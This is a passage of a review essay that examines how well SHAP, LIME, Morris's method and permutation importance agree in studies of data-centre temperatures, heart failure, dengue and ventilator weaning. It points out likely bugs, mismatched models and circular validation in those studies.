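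Hriez does not explain the zero, but a bug in matching the feature names, Residual_t1 to Residual_t10, could produce it. A program that searches LIME's output for "Residual_t1" will also find "Residual_t10", and could overwrite the newest error's score with the oldest one's. The two would then tie for last place, as they appear to here. If so, the low correlations are not evidence about LIME as a method. Hriez attributes them to LIME's sensitivity to operating conditions, but the same bug in every scenario would also make the correlations vary, because the newest error's true rank varies between scenarios.

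How severe the disagreement looks depends on how agreement is measured. In one outlet scenario where the newest error mattered most, the Pearson correlation between LIME's scores and the other methods' scores was between 0.05 and 0.32. Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the scores instead of their ranks, so losing the largest score affects it more than it affects a rank-based measure.

### Heart failure

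Only one of three clinical studies that apply several methods measured how well the methods agreed. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (Li, 2026) used data on 2,169 patients with 15 features each. Logistic regression was the most accurate of ten models, and Li explained it with SHAP and LIME, averaging LIME's absolute weights over 50 patients.

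Both methods ranked left ventricular ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) first, diabetes second and age third. Two random rankings of 15 features would match in the first three places about once in 2,700 attempts. The rankings differ from fourth place on. SHAP put high blood pressure fourth and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, fifth. LIME put anaemia fourth and high blood pressure fifth. The methods share four of their top five features, so the top-five overlap is 0.8.

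Li calls the top-three result "100% concordance" and presents it as a validation of the explanations, but the methods were likely to agree closely on this model. Logistic regression is built on a weighted sum, and Li had standardised the features, so SHAP and LIME should both come close to ranking them by the size of their weights. SHAP explained the weighted sum and LIME the probability, but for any one patient, converting the sum to a probability multiplies every feature's slope by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. The model's 15 weights alone would have given much the same ranking. The study does not show whether SHAP and LIME would agree on a model whose features can't be ranked directly from its weights.

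The ranking also seems medically sensible, since doctors use ejection fraction to diagnose and classify heart failure. But this is weak evidence for the ranking, because the model reproduces a risk score based on clinical guidelines instead of predicting what later happened to the patients, a limitation Li acknowledges as "outcome circularity". If the guidelines give ejection fraction a large weight, an accurate model will too, and both explanation methods will rank it highly.

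### Dengue

*A novel interpretable and real-time dengue prediction framework using clinical blood parameters* (Haque, Absur and colleagues, 2025) applies SHAP, LIME, Morris's method and permutation importance to blood tests from about 1,000 patients in Bangladesh. It presents the results in separate tables and plots and does not measure agreement between the methods.

The final model is a small decision tree with three features: white blood cell count, platelet count and platelet distribution width, which indicates how much platelets vary in size. It correctly classified all but one of 198 test patients. The table shows the two sets of global scores that Haque and colleagues published as numbers.

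| Feature | Morris, μ* | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| White blood cell count | 0.702 | 0.237 |
| Platelet count | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Platelet distribution width | 0 | 0 |

The methods rank the top two features in different orders, but the gaps are small. Low white cell and platelet counts are standard clinical signs of dengue, so both rankings are medically plausible.

Platelet distribution width is harder to explain, because it scores zero here but SHAP ranks it third and LIME lists it as a factor for both patients whose predictions it explains. Morris's method and permutation importance are unlikely to miss the feature's interactions with others, as Haque and colleagues suggest they do, because an elementary effect includes every interaction in full and shuffling a feature also disrupts its interactions.

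The Morris scores suggest a better explanation. If the output is the predicted class, 0 or 1, and each step has the usual length of 2/3, every elementary effect has size 0 or 1.5. A μ* of 0.774 then means that about 52% of the steps changed the diagnosis, and the corresponding σ is 0.75, the value Haque and colleagues report. So Morris's method was almost certainly applied to the predicted diagnosis and not to its probability.

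A decision tree can use a feature that never changes the diagnosis. For example, the last split might separate patients with a 90% probability of dengue from patients with a 99% probability. Both groups are diagnosed with dengue, so the feature used there affects the probability but not the class. The tree's own importance scores fit this explanation, because all three features score at least 0.28. The high σ for the other two features is partly a consequence of the yes-or-no output and is not good evidence of interactions.

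The SHAP plot includes haemoglobin, which is not one of the tree's three features, so SHAP was apparently explaining a different model. Its disagreement with Morris's method about platelet distribution width may come from the difference in models, the choice of output or both. Haque and colleagues treat the differing ranks as informative contrasts between the methods, but that conclusion would require applying every method to the same model and output.

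Even a proper measurement of agreement would have meant little with so few features, because two random rankings of three features have the same top two, in either order, a third of the time.

### Weaning from a ventilator

Lin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning to Predict Successful Weaning*, studied 963 patients in Taiwan who had needed a ventilator for more than 21 days. They used 300 features to predict who would become able to breathe without it, and explained their best model, XGBoost, with SHAP, LIME and what they call a partial dependence plot. They too show the results without measuring how well the methods agree.

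SHAP, partial dependence and LIME agree on peak airway pressure, the highest pressure that the ventilator reaches during a breath. In the SHAP plot, a lower pressure in week 9 goes with a higher chance of success. The partial dependence plot shows the chance falling once the pressure exceeds about 20 cmH₂O. For a patient with a pressure of 34 cmH₂O, the model gave a 20% chance of success, and LIME listed the high pressure among the reasons. For another patient, with a pressure of 16 cmH₂O, the model gave an 83% chance, and LIME listed the low pressure among the reasons.

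The partial dependence plot shows SHAP values for each pressure, not average predictions, so it could hardly have contradicted the SHAP results. LIME is a separate method and also appears to agree with SHAP, but two patients are far too few for a global ranking.

The features also include lagged copies of the same measurement, such as a separate average of peak pressure for each week from the fourth to the ninth. These averages are likely to be strongly correlated, so the rank of any single week is partly arbitrary, as with other near-duplicate features. Lin and colleagues avoided some of this problem by adding up the model's own importance scores within groups. Ventilator measurements accounted for 31% of the total, other vital signs 27%, fluid balance 20% and laboratory tests 18%. These shares are easier to interpret than the rank of week-9 pressure, and they would change less if the model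 shifted its reliance from one week to another.

The influence of week 9 ventilator pressure may also partly reflect how the data set fills in missing values. Successfully weaned patients had spent an average of 34.6 days on a ventilator, and week 9 begins on day 57. Most of them would have had no pressure to record by then, so their values must have come from earlier weeks or some other estimate. SHAP and LIME cannot reveal this, because they measure how much the model relies on a feature, regardless of where its values came from.

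### How often researchers use SHAP alone

Only a minority of studies in this field apply several methods. *Current methods in explainable artificial intelligence and future prospects for integrative physiology* (Finzel, 2025) lists the explanation methods in 67 papers published between 2020 and 2024. SHAP is listed for more than half of them. It is the only method listed for 19 papers, while both SHAP and LIME are listed for 12, including the weaning study. Morris's method is not listed for any of the papers.

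Finzel included only papers that had enough citations and appeared in the first 100 search results, so these counts describe prominent work rather than the whole field. They also show only which methods each paper used. The weaning study, for example, lists SHAP and LIME but does not compare their rankings.

Research on wearable devices shows a similar pattern. Abdelaal and colleagues describe SHAP as "a prominent choice" because it adapts to many kinds of model. Of the 25 studies in their review, 16 presented their explanations mainly as graphs or other images. Bar charts are easy to read, but exact scores are hard to recover from them, and small gaps between features can disappear. Readers can trace the likely sources of the odd results for data-centre temperatures and dengue only because Hriez printed the correlations to four decimal places and Haque and colleagues printed both μ* and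 σ.
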